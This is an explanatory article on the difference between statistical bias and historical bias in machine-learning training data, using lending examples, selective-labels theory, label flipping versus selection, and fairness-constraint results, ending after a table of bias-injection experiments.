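# Statistical bias and historical bias in training data

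## Two meanings of "biased data"

People call the data behind a predictive model "biased" for two different faults, statistical bias and historical bias. Data have statistical bias when they misrepresent the world as it is now, because the sample included the wrong cases or someone recorded the cases incorrectly. Data have historical bias when they reflect the effects of past prejudice on the world, which can happen even if they are complete and correct. Either fault can lead a model to treat a group of people badly. The two faults call for different remedies and raise different moral and legal arguments, but it is often hard to find out which one a given set of records has.

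### How a model learns from past cases

Suppose a bank wants to predict which applicants will repay a loan. It collects the files of earlier borrowers. Each file holds features, recorded facts such as income, occupation or the number of late payments, and a label, the value the model has to predict, here "repaid" or "defaulted". A learning algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features with as little error as possible over all the files. In a simple case the rule is a weighted sum that adds points for income and subtracts points for each late payment, and the bank lends to anyone whose total clears a cutoff. The target population is everyone to whom the bank will apply the rule, in this case everyone who asks for a loan.

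The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan) describes this as induction, the drawing of general rules from specific examples, and stresses that the rules are only as reliable as the examples. The algorithm cannot distinguish a pattern worth learning (smoking is associated with cancer) from a stereotype (girls like pink), because the difference depends on social norms and moral judgments that are not in the table. Developers normally hold back some files for a final check. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes a hypothetical lender that trains on 600 of its 1,000 files, uses 100 to choose between versions and keeps 300 for the test. This procedure exposes a rule that fits its training files too closely, but not a fault that runs through all 1,000 files.

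Much of the confusion about biased data comes from mixing up decision labels, which record what a person or institution decided (such as "approved"), with outcome labels, which record what happened afterwards (such as "repaid"). Barocas and colleagues treat predicting each as a separate form of automation. A program that grades essays by imitating teachers' marks can at best reproduce the teachers' judgment, including their prejudices. A model that predicts repayment is meant to predict what the loan officer was trying to guess, rather than the officer's opinion. They warn, however, that many attempts to predict a seemingly objective target actually reproduce human judgment. For example, if an employer tries to predict "good employees" using managers' performance reviews as labels, the model predicts the managers' opinions.

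### Statistical and historical bias defined

*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) provides the classification that best fits these problems. It defines statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the sample used to train a model and "the world as it currently is". This mismatch has two parts, sampling bias and measurement error. Sampling bias, also called selection bias, arises when the cases in the data do not represent the target population. A common form is underrepresentation, where a group makes up a smaller share of the data than of the target population. Measurement error is a gap between a recorded value and the quantity it stands for. It is called differential when it is larger for one group than for another, and it can then make predictions about that group especially inaccurate.

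Mitchell and colleagues add that even representative and accurate data may record "objectionable social structures". They call this societal bias, though it is more commonly called historical bias. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) restates their scheme as a series of gaps. Historical bias is the difference between how things are and how they could and ought to be, while statistical bias is the difference between how things are and what the data show. Its example is redlining, the American practice of withholding mortgages from neighbourhoods on racial grounds. Because of redlining, people live in different housing than they would have without discrimination, and a correct list of addresses records that historical bias. If the list got some groups' housing wrong, say because they reported it less often, the error would be statistical bias.

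An auditor can in principle measure the gap between the data and the world by counting again, but nobody can measure the gap between the world and a just world without first taking a view on what justice requires. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes such a view in its definition of historical bias, for which it also lists the names "social bias", "life bias" and "structural bias". By this definition, historical bias exists when a variable relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic such as race or sex although "in principle it should not", and its presence is conditional on the assumption that the groups have equal potential. Some writers doubt that an accurate record should be described with the word "bias" at all.

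Statisticians object to the phrase "biased data" for a different reason. In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, a procedure for calculating an unknown quantity from data, and it equals the procedure's average result minus the true value. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a retailer whose forecast delivery times are consistently a few hours too early has a biased estimator. Mitchell and colleagues concede the point in a footnote, explaining that they mean the bias that unrepresentative or mismeasured data, or a badly specified model, can produce in an estimate, such as the chance of repayment given income. This implies that the same data can bias one estimate but not another. Records of approved borrowers, for example, may give a good estimate of the default rate among a bank's customers but a bad one among its applicants.

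The idea behind historical bias is older than the current literature. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about computer systems in general, used the term "preexisting bias" for bias that has its roots in social institutions, practices and attitudes and so is there before anyone builds the system. Suresh and Guttag suggest that this maps onto their own "historical bias" where it concerns stereotypes reflected in datasets. Their framework counts seven sources of harm over the life of a machine-learning system. Four of them arise outside the training data:

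- aggregation bias, from using one model for groups that need different ones;
- learning bias, from a training objective that widens gaps in performance;
- evaluation bias, from testing on an unrepresentative benchmark;
- deployment bias, from using a model for something other than its intended purpose.

The other three, historical, representation and measurement bias, concern the data a model learns from. Suresh and Guttag say that historical bias arises "even if data is perfectly measured and sampled". Measurement bias concerns features and labels that are poor proxies. A proxy is a measured variable that stands in for another, such as a grade average for success at college. Representation bias is slightly wider than sampling bias. If pregnant people make up 5 per cent of a medical target population and 5 per cent of the data, the sample is representative, but the model still has few cases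 to learn from and will probably perform worse for them. Suresh and Guttag count this as representation bias, although it is not a mismatch with the world under Mitchell and colleagues' definition.

Two hypothetical cases in the same paper show why anyone building a model should distinguish between these kinds of bias, since similar symptoms can have different causes. A medical researcher finds that her model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She suspects that it has seen too few women, adds more female patients, and performance improves. A colleague finds that his hiring model, trained on people's ratings of candidates, seldom picks women. He also adds more women, but nothing changes because the new records have the same kind of ratings.

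### One lender, four faults

A single lender's files can be flawed in at least four relevant ways. The example below uses a hypothetical lender and some real evidence.

A lender's data may contain too few applicants from one group. In its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, describes a bank whose model gives women lower credit scores, possibly because few women applied for loans in the past. The model then fits the patterns that hold for men and may predict low repayment for women even if the women in the data repaid more often. Suppose part-time work is associated with default among men but not among women, and the lender has records of 90 male part-timers, of whom 36 repaid, and 10 female part-timers, of whom 9 repaid. The overall repayment rate for part-timers is 45 per cent, so a model that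 doesn't use applicants' sex would reject them all if the cutoff were 50 per cent. With 50 men and 50 women repaying at the same rates as before, the overall rate would be 65 per cent, and the same model would accept them. If half of today's part-time applicants are women, 65 per cent is the right figure, and the lender has a sampling problem that more records of women would fix.

More records would not help with repayments that the lender's data never captured, because the new records would have the same gap. Mitchell and colleagues note that some measures of past repayment count only loans from formal banking institutions, while immigrant communities, at least historically, made more use of informal lending. If two applicants have each repaid ten loans on time, one to a bank and the other to a lender within the community, the data will show ten repaid loans for the first and none for the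 second. This error is in a feature, and it is differential because it understates one group's record more than another's.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021), by Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson, found that American credit scores were noisier for disadvantaged groups, with a model fit 16 to 18 per cent lower on one measure. The noise came mainly from the credit reports themselves, such as "thin" files with few entries, so a better prediction method could not remove it. In the paper's model of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for all groups cut the disparities in loan approval by about half. This kind of noise can harm a group even if it doesn't make the group look worse on average, because a reliable borrower with a thin file has no way to stand out from a risky one.

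A flawed credit score can also understate the risk of a disadvantaged group. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. Among those aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61 per cent of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on some payment in the next four years, compared with 47 per cent of White people, so the score understated the difference in risk between the two groups. Blattner and Nelson had found no such pattern among mortgage applicants, a narrower population, so the direction of the error may well depend on the population studied.

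The lender may also have trained its model on the wrong labels, such as the past approvals of a loan officer who was prejudiced against one group. The model could predict approval well and pass every test the lender runs, because the test files contain the same officer's decisions. Authors disagree about what to call this problem. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) follows a report by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker that separates errors in data collection from structural bias. Its example of structural bias is promotion records from an industry that systematically promoted men, which puts these decision labels under historical bias. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) instead calls training data "statistically biased" when a past decision-maker has misjudged people's true qualifications. Suresh and Guttag likewise say that labels representing human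 decisions can introduce measurement bias.

Both classifications are right, because each measures the label against a different quantity. The label "approved" accurately records the officer's decision in every file, even though his decisions were unjust. It is a poor proxy for creditworthiness, because it is wrong for every applicant he refused who would have repaid, and wrong more often in the group he disliked. Which quantity matters depends on what the lender uses the label for. Hardly any lender wants to predict a former employee's opinions for their own sake, so in most uses the label is a mismeasurement, and treating it as one points to a remedy, which is a better label. The term "label bias" covers any case in which labels depart from the intended quantity more, or in a different direction, for one group than for another, whatever the cause. Creditworthiness is itself hard to pin down.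 Barocas and colleagues remark that it is not an intrinsic property that people have or lack. Lenders constructed it for their own purposes, and there is no instrument against which to check it.

Finally, one group may have defaulted more even if the lender's data are representative, its features correct and its labels accurate about who repaid. Bakker and colleagues found that by age 30, 73 per cent of Black Americans had a payment at least 90 days overdue on their credit report, against 36 per cent of White Americans. Exclusion from jobs and property, which left some families with less to fall back on, seems to explain only part of such differences. Income and wealth together accounted for at most 10 to 35 per cent of the gaps between groups. Childhood surroundings appeared to matter more. By comparing children who moved at different ages, Bakker and colleagues attributed at least half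 of the variation between home towns to the effect of growing up there, though they regard the extension of that result to racial gaps as suggestive. Past discrimination also helped to determine who grew up where, so a lender cannot infer the amount of historical bias from a difference in wealth.

Worse loan terms are another way that past treatment can lead to present default. Pacific Standard's *Predatory Lending Is Another Form of American Housing Discrimination* describes research by Patrick Bayer, Fernando Ferreira and Stephen Ross, who found that minority borrowers, even those with good credit, were substantially more likely to end up with high-cost mortgages. Such mortgages have higher monthly payments and more often end in default or foreclosure. A label that records one of these defaults is accurate, but it doesn't measure how the borrower would have managed on ordinary terms. If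 that is what the lender wants to know, the problem is partly one of measurement and not purely historical bias.

### When past decisions determine whose repayment is seen

In the ICO's bank example, the model learned from whether earlier borrowers repaid their loans. The ICO gives past prejudice as a second possible explanation for the low scores, because if the bank used to reject women more often, a model trained on such data is likely to reproduce the pattern. That would follow directly if the labels were approvals. When the label is repayment, past rejections affect the model differently, because women whom the bank refused had no loans to repay and so are missing from the data on borrowers.

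Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used the term for data in which the observed outcomes are a consequence of earlier human choices. Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Alexander D'Amour, one of Mitchell's co-authors, met the same difficulty as a graduate student advising a microlending company. He recalls in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025) that he could easily check the model wherever it was stricter than the human loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and the company knew how they turned out. Where the model would have lent and the officers had not, there was no outcome to check. A lender hoping to extend credit to people it used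 to refuse needs those missing outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites findings that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate a credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

How much harm the gap does depends on why the outcomes are missing. They are missing at random if, among people with the same recorded features, those with and without a loan would have repaid at the same rate. Write X for the features, Y = 1 for repayment and Z = 1 for a granted loan; the condition is then

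P(Y = 1 | X, Z = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X).

If this assumption holds, and the bank lent to at least some people of every kind, the approved borrowers can stand in for the refused applicants who resemble them. The assumption fails if the officers acted on something informative that nobody wrote down, such as an applicant's manner in the interview, because the outcomes are then missing not at random. Sometimes the bank never lent to anyone with certain features. Mitchell and colleagues discuss two approaches to this problem, extrapolating from the people who received the favourable decision or assuming that all the others would have turned out badly. They doubt that assumptions like the second are likely to hold, and note that models can perform poorly on kinds of people absent from their training data. Credit analysts use a family of methods called reject inference to estimate how refused applicants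 would have repaid.

Prejudice can make the disfavoured group look like the better risk in such data. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 700 of whom would repay. The officer approves 800 people from the group he favours, and 640 of them (80 per cent) repay. From the other group he approves only the 200 who look safest, and 190 of them (95 per cent) repay. The disfavoured group therefore has the higher repayment rate in the records, which omit the 510 people in that group whom he refused and who would have repaid.

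*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) shows that a model adjusted to be fair to the people in its training data can still be unfair in the wider population. Kallus and Zhou simulated 100,000 loan applicants in two equally sized groups, described by their number of bank accounts and of missed payments, and deleted the repayment outcome of everyone a past policy had refused. They then adjusted the model to meet equal opportunity, which requires that people who would repay be approved at the same rate in each group. The adjustment worked among the borrowers in the data but not among all applicants. Whatever cutoff they set for the advantaged group, the matching cutoff for the disadvantaged group was higher than it would have been with complete data. The score itself was sound, because in the simulation applicants with the same features had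 the same chance of repaying whether they had been approved or refused. The error came from using approved borrowers to represent their whole group in the adjustment. Kallus and Zhou also proved that, under certain conditions, if past screening was harsher on one group, the remaining unfairness falls on that same group.

Loan data can therefore have both biases at once. Refused applicants are missing from the data, which is sampling bias by any definition, and they may have been refused because of prejudice. Among the remaining borrowers, some defaults may reflect a real disadvantage with historical causes, and some recorded features may be wrong.

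These faults have different remedies. Underrepresentation calls for more cases, while a bad proxy calls for a better measurement, which more cases will not supply. For historical bias, Suresh and Guttag suggest that it may help to over- or under-sample on purpose, making the data less representative so that the model does not learn the world as it is. Mitchell and colleagues think there may be no technical solution. A lender that mistakes one fault for another can waste effort on a remedy that does nothing, or distort data that were correct. Yet the data alone may not reveal which fault they have. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* describes label biases as "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data", since a recorded difference between groups may come from biased labels or from a real difference, and the records look the same either way.

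## What the mathematics can and cannot tell apart

The same prejudice can make a model too harsh on a group or too generous to it, depending on which label the model predicts. Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan, and all 200 have the same recorded features. In each group, 50 are safe borrowers with a 90 per cent chance of repaying and 50 are riskier borrowers with a 60 per cent chance. The loan officer can tell in the interview which applicants are safe, but he doesn't record it. He approves everyone in group A but only the 50 safe applicants in group B.

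| Label | Cases in the data | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | all applicants | 100% | 50% |
| Repaid | approved applicants | 75% | 90% |
| Approved and repaid | all applicants | 75% | 45% |
| *True repayment rate* | *all applicants* | *75%* | *75%* |

The two groups are equally good risks, but a model that predicts approval will penalise group B. A model that predicts repayment will favour group B, because its training data includes only safe borrowers from that group. If the lender fills in the missing outcomes by counting every refused applicant as a defaulter, as in the third row, the model will penalise group B again.

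Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that the favourable error in the second row follows from three conditions: the labels are selective, the decision-maker holds one group to a different standard, and he acts on informative facts that the records lack. Under these conditions, as his prejudice against a group increases, the model's predictions for that group become more favourable or stay the same. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal".

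The proof uses the fact that, for people with given features, the model's prediction equals their true repayment rate plus a bonus. The bonus is the average amount by which approved applicants are more likely to repay than their features suggest. In the example, it is zero for group A and 15 points for group B. Raising the approval threshold for group B removes its least promising borrowers from the data, so group B's bonus grows or stays the same, while group A's does not change.

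When the label is the decision itself, or "approved and repaid", more prejudice makes the predictions less favourable. Rambachan and Roth call this bias inheritance. In these cases, prejudice changes the label. When the label is repayment alone, every label stays correct and prejudice changes only who is in the data.

Bias reversal does not make the predictions accurate. As the officer's prejudice grows, the estimate for group B moves further from the truth, so its statistical bias increases even though the error helps the group. A lender that trusted the 90 per cent figure and lent to everyone in group B would see 25 per cent of them default instead of the expected 10.

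The result also covers decisions where prejudice produces more labels instead of fewer. If police officers search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion, they will find contraband on a smaller share of those they search, so a model trained on the searches will rate Black pedestrians as lower risks. Rambachan and Roth tested this on records of New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013, which include over 350,000 searches. They treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the unrecorded information and deleted selected searches to imitate different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice rose, fewer Black pedestrians fell in the top half of predicted risk when the model predicted contraband, and more did when it predicted whether officers would search them. The test confirms that the theorem works on realistic features, but it isn't evidence of how the officers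 behaved, because the prejudice was simulated.

Bias reversal can fail in several ways. Rambachan and Roth assume that the outcome label is correct, which rules out a police officer who plants evidence. The model must also know each person's group or be able to infer it from other features. In the loan example, all 200 applicants look the same without a group field, so the model would predict 80 per cent repayment for everyone (120 of the 150 approved loans were repaid). When the features only partly reveal the group, the effect can even be the opposite. Bias reversal also depends on which people the loan officer refuses. If he had rejected half of group B by tossing a coin, the other half would have repaid at 75 per cent and the outcome labels would have given the correct rate.

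### Flipped labels and missing cases

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, asked what each kind of distortion does to the probabilities in a dataset. Let p be the true chance of a good outcome for people in one group with given features, and p′ the chance that appears in the data. With label flipping, someone changes a share u of the group's good labels to bad and a share v of its bad labels to good. Then

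p′ = (1 − u)p + v(1 − p).

This is a linear function of p. If a third of the good labels become bad and nothing else changes, p′ is two thirds of p, whatever a person's features are.

With selection, the labels stay correct but some cases never reach the data. If a share s₁ of the people with good outcomes and a share s₀ of those with bad outcomes get in, then

p′/(1 − p′) = (s₁/s₀) × p/(1 − p).

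The fractions p/(1 − p) and p′/(1 − p′) are odds, so selection multiplies the group's odds by a constant. The loan officer's decisions fit this formula. He approved 45 of the 75 people in group B who would have repaid, or 60 per cent, and 5 of the 25 who would have defaulted, or 20 per cent. The constant is 60/20, or 3, and it turns true odds of 3 to 1 into recorded odds of 9 to 1, the 90 per cent in the table.

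Both formulas assume that the distortion depends only on a person's group and true outcome. Favier and colleagues accept that this is a simplification, but it means that each distortion leaves a recognisable pattern, which they illustrate with an invented dataset of 100 candidates.

| Highest degree | Men with a good label | Women with a good label |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
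| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

At every degree the women's rate is two thirds of the men's. Label flipping would produce exactly this pattern if sex made no difference among people with the same degree and someone had changed one in three of the women's good labels to bad. Reversing those changes would give 15 of the 37 women a good label, or 41 per cent. That is still below the men's 71 per cent, because fewer of the women have higher degrees.

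However, label flipping could not have produced these data if men and women had the same true rate overall. No man with only a bachelor's degree has a good label, and every man with a doctorate has one. Flipping at any steady rate would have created exceptions in at least one of these groups, so under this model the men's labels are unchanged and their true rate is 71 per cent. Two thirds of the women with doctorates still have a good label, so at most a third of the women's good labels can have been flipped, and their true rate is at most 41 per cent.

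Favier and colleagues prove that selection can reconcile any dataset with equal overall rates. This is because equal rates require only that the missing cases account for the ratio between the two groups' odds. Here the odds of a good label are 45 to 18 for men and 10 to 27 for women. If the men's records are complete and women have the same true odds, there should be about 68 women with good labels for the 27 with bad ones, but only 10 of those 68 reached the data. Alternatively, the women's records could be complete and most of the men with bad labels missing, in which case the overall rate would be 27 per cent for both sexes. There are endless combinations in between.

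The women in this dataset could therefore have very different true rates. In each row below the men's true rate is 71 per cent.

| Assumption about the true world | Distortion | Women's true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The records are right | None | 27% |
| Equal chances at each degree | A third of women's good labels changed to bad | 41% |
| Equal chances overall | Most women with good labels missing | 71% |

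The data can rule out some explanations, but usually several remain. Selection cannot have produced these data from a world where men and women had equal chances at each degree level, because no single constant turns the men's odds into the women's at both the master's and the doctoral level. In a second invented dataset, men and women do equally well with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, but men do better with a master's. Flipping labels cannot have produced that pattern from equal chances at each degree level. It could have produced it from equal chances overall, with a shared rate anywhere from a third to two thirds.

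Under both formulas, correcting the scores normally leaves the order of people within each group unchanged. The correction therefore amounts to choosing a different cutoff for each group, and Favier and colleagues point out that we can't tell which cutoffs are right without outside information.

Requiring demographic parity, so that the model favours men and women at the same rate, can fail to avoid this problem even when the true rates are equal. Suppose the last row of the table is correct. The right model then gives a woman with a master's degree an 87 per cent chance of a good outcome and a woman with a doctorate a 93 per cent chance. Its predictions for the 37 women in the data average only about 41 per cent, because the missing women mostly had higher degrees, which leaves women with only a bachelor's overrepresented. Forcing that average up to 71 per cent would make the predictions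 for women too high. Favier and colleagues use this result to explain why, in simulations by Wick and colleagues, methods that enforced parity worked for flipped labels but not for selection.

### Two assumptions called "We're All Equal"

Favier and colleagues use the name "We're All Equal" for the assumption in the middle row, that the outcome does not depend on the group once the features are known. The name is confusing because *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) had already used it for the assumption that the groups as a whole have similar abilities for the task. That earlier assumption is closer to equal chances overall, the last row of the table, which Favier and colleagues call statistical parity. Under the newer meaning, the women's lower share of doctorates is an acceptable reason for a lower overall rate, but under the older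 one that share would itself be suspect.

Friedler and colleagues separate what a decision-maker wants to know from what anyone can measure. The "construct space" contains the qualities a decision should be based on, such as an applicant's perseverance. The "observed space" contains the available measurements, such as the applicant's score on a perseverance survey. An algorithm maps the observed space to a "decision space", for example admission or rejection. They call the process fair if people who are close together in the construct space receive similar decisions. Since nobody can observe the construct space, checking this requires an assumption about how it relates to the observed space.

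Under one possible assumption, which Friedler and colleagues call "what you see is what you get", the distance between any two people in the observed space differs from their distance in the construct space by at most a small number, such as 0.01. A developer who accepts this can be confident that treating people with similar records similarly is fair. Friedler and colleagues show that without such an assumption, there is no guarantee of fairness as they define it.

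The alternative is to assume that the groups are equal in the construct space, so any gap between them in the observed space comes from how society treated them or how they were measured. A developer who assumes this will aim for similar decisions across groups. For the 100 candidates, "what you see is what you get" supports leaving the women's rate at 27 per cent, while group equality supports raising it to match the men's. Each policy is unfair under the other's assumption, and the records provide no basis for choosing between them.

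People can hold the equality assumption in two ways, and the equations are the same for both. Some mean that the groups have the same abilities now and the measurements are wrong, which is a factual claim about statistical bias. Others accept that the groups currently differ, but think a decision-maker should treat them as equal because the difference comes from circumstances outside anyone's control. This policy is a response to historical bias.

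### When a fairness constraint repairs the data

If the groups really are equal, imposing a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for equal opportunity (equal approval rates among those who would repay). They assume that the rule with the fewest possible errors given the features accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both, with its errors spread evenly over all kinds of people. These assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates.

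Group B makes up a share r of the population, and only its data are damaged. A share β₊ of its good cases and a share β₋ of its bad cases stay in the data, and a share ν of the remaining good cases then receive a bad label. The theorem concerns the rule that makes the fewest errors on the damaged data while satisfying equal opportunity there. This is the best possible rule for the undamaged world if

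(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

Suppose group A is three times the size of group B, and the best rule is wrong a third of the time. It accepts 270 people from group A, of whom 180 repay, and 90 from group B, of whom 60 repay. Now suppose two thirds of group B's repayers are missing from the data. The people the rule would accept from group B then appear in the records as 20 repayers and 30 defaulters. An algorithm that only minimises errors will reject all of them, because that makes 20 errors instead of 30.

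Under equal opportunity, an algorithm that rejects every repayer in group B must also reject every repayer in group A. That would add 90 errors in group A to avoid 10 in group B, so the algorithm keeps the best rule. The first inequality generalizes this comparison. The second ensures that accepting everybody would not reduce errors either. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, both inequalities hold however many of group B's cases are missing or mislabelled, as long as not all of them are.

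The constraint works because the damage affects group B's good cases regardless of their features. The best rule therefore accepts the same share of good cases in the damaged data as in the original population, and still satisfies equal opportunity. It would not generally satisfy demographic parity. For example, if a perfect rule accepts half of each group and half of group B's good cases then go missing, the rule appears to accept only a third of group B. The best rule still satisfies equalised odds, which also requires equal rates of wrongly accepting people, when cases are missing but not when labels are flipped. Giving more weight to group B's good cases can correct either kind of damage alone, but may fail when both occur.

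Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, showed that in Blum and Stangl's setting the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relaxed the assumption of evenly spread errors. The best rule may be wrong more often for some people than for others, as long as its error rate stays below a fixed limit under one half for everyone and the base rates remain equal. They derived separate conditions under which demographic parity succeeds too. A further extension covers any population and any family of rules, provided that the best rule in the family already satisfies equal opportunity and is robust in a sense they define. Their method rests on a formula that includes both label flipping and selection:

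p′ = (Pp + Q)/(Rp + S),

where P, Q, R and S are constants for each group.

Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may be unrealistic in some settings. They intend the assumption for cases such as certain alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates. If groups of borrowers currently repay at different rates, a lender cannot rely on the theorem to find the most accurate rule for today's applicants.

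Kallus and Zhou's finding that unfairness can survive such a constraint is compatible with the theorem, because the two results make different assumptions about which cases are missing. In Blum and Stangl's model, every good case from group B is equally likely to be missing, whatever its features. Kallus and Zhou consider lenders who select by features, so good payers with weaker-looking files are more likely to be missing.

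Suppose 100 people in each group would repay, 60 with high credit scores and 40 with middling ones, and that the scores are accurate. In the past the lender approved all of group A's repayers but only 75 of group B's, 60 with high scores and 15 with middling ones. A new rule that lends only to high scorers would reach 60 per cent of the repayers in each group. In the lender's records, however, which cover only people it approved, the rule appears to reach 60 per cent in group A and 80 per cent in group B (60 of 75). To equalise the recorded rates, a developer could also lend to half of group A's middling scorers. The records would then show 80 per cent for both groups, but the change would have raised the actual rate in group A to 80 per cent and left group B's at 60 per cent.

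Kallus and Zhou call the cause "disparate benefit of the doubt", because the old lender approved a larger share of group A's creditworthy applicants than of group B's. In the loan simulation described earlier, they found that this disparity disadvantaged the same group under every adjusted rule that approved between 58 and 95 per cent of the good payers in the training data.

They also used New York's stop-and-frisk records to train a model that predicts who is not carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to target 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by precinct and race. The estimated share of innocent people targeted stayed at 11 per cent for non-Hispanic White residents, but was 14 per cent for Black residents, 15 per cent for Black Hispanic residents and 20 per cent for White Hispanic residents. These estimates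 depend on the strong assumption that people whom the police singled out resemble others of the same race and precinct in every other recorded respect, including the grounds for suspicion.

Rambachan and Roth used records from the same programme and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion because the two papers make different assumptions about why outcomes are missing. Rambachan and Roth assume that the officer acts on information outside the records, which distorts the scores themselves. Kallus and Zhou assume that outcomes are missing at random, so only the cutoffs are wrong. Which result applies to a lender's data depends on whether its officers acted on information they did not record.

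### Identical records from different worlds

The loan example at the start of this section gave group B's true repayment rate, but the bank could not know it. Its files show that it approved 50 of the 100 applicants and that 45 of those 50 repaid. If the refused half would have repaid at 60 per cent, the group's true rate is 75 per cent, the same as group A's. If the officer refused people at random, the refused half would have repaid at 90 per cent and group B really is the better risk. If they would have repaid at 30 per cent, the group's rate is 60 per cent, making it the worse risk. The files would be the same in all three cases. Without further assumptions, the bank can conclude only that between 45 and 95 of the 100 applicants would have repaid.

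Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, recommend reporting such ranges instead of a single figure. An analyst describes the suspected bias in a causal graph, sets a limit on its strength and calculates the highest and lowest values a fairness measure could take. For example, if the bank is confident that between 50 and 90 per cent of the refused applicants would have repaid, the range for group B narrows to between 70 and 90 per cent.

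Fawkes and colleagues found that realistic amounts of bias often made the range too wide to be useful. Demographic parity was the most robust measure, while measures of how often a model's predictions prove correct in each group were the least robust. They also reviewed 14 datasets commonly used to test fairness methods. Every dataset had at least one of three problems: a poor proxy as its label, a selected sample, or outcomes influenced by the institution's other policies (as when a bank's interest rates affect who defaults). About 60 per cent had all three.

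An analyst who knows the type of bias may still be unable to work out its size. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which developers write down how they think the data became biased, and a neural network then learns to predict the unbiased label. The developers also have to supply the rates of bias, from background knowledge or from a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased values. If the system learns the rates and the classifier together from biased data alone, several classifiers fit the data equally well, and some may be biased.

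Adriaensen and colleagues model historical bias in features with the same transformation as measurement bias. In their example of measurement bias, a lender uses days worked in the past three years as a proxy for job stability, which understates the stability of women who took maternity leave. For historical bias, they give the example of discrimination that limits people's job opportunities and lowers their incomes, so that they really do default more often. In both cases the developer converts an unfavourable value into the value the person should have had.

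The two examples could produce different repayment patterns. If the number of days worked understates women's job stability, women should repay more often than men with the same number of recorded days. If discrimination has lowered women's incomes, and repayment depends on actual income, women should repay as often as men with the same income. But a higher repayment rate among women would not prove that days worked understates their stability, because an officer who approved only the safest women would produce the same pattern.

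When the distortion affects the label, even this clue disappears. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups received loans, all with the same recorded features, and the files show 75 repayments in group A and 60 in group B. Perhaps 75 people in group B repaid, but a clerk wrongly recorded 15 of them as defaulters. Or perhaps only 60 repaid, and another 15 would have done so if past discrimination had not left their families without savings. In both cases one in five good outcomes has become a bad one, so p′ = 0.8p. If the clerk made errors, p is the rate at which people in group B actually repaid, and if discrimination was the cause, p is the rate at which they would have repaid without it.

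The 200 files are the same in both cases, but the lender's decisions would have different results. A lender that assumes a 75 per cent chance of repayment and lends to the next 100 similar applicants from group B can expect 75 to repay if the clerk was at fault and 60 if the cause was discrimination. Bank statements could show whether the 15 people paid. If they did not pay, the lender would still have to decide whether to judge group B by its actual repayment rate of 60 per cent or by the 75 per cent rate it would have had without the discrimination.

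## Experiments that add bias to data on purpose

A researcher who damages a dataset on purpose knows exactly what is wrong with it, which a lender usually doesn't know about its own files. She splits the dataset into a training part and a test part, removes or alters some of the training cases, and trains a model on what remains. She then checks the model's predictions against the unaltered test cases. By varying the damage, she can measure how much each kind of fault harms each group.

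### Missing people and flipped labels

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared two ways of biasing training data across eight pairings of a dataset and a disadvantaged group. They either removed 20, 80 or 100 per cent of the group from the training data, or kept everyone and changed the same percentages of the group's positive labels to negative. A positive label is the one that tends to bring a benefit, such as a good credit rating or, in the medical datasets, a diagnosis that leads to treatment. The models' inputs did not include group membership.

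They mainly report the equal opportunity gap, which is the share of actual positives that the model recognises in the advantaged group minus the same share in the disadvantaged group. On the undamaged Adult dataset, which records incomes from the 1994 US census, the model recognised 61 per cent of high-earning men and 53 per cent of high-earning women, a gap of 0.08. The table gives average gaps over ten runs. Its last column, on proxies, is explained below.

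| Positive label and disadvantaged group | No damage | 80% of group removed | All removed | 20% of positives flipped | All flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, women (Adult) | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| High income, unmarried people (Adult) | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| No reoffending, Black defendants (Compas) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
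| Low violent crime, non-white communities (Crime) | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
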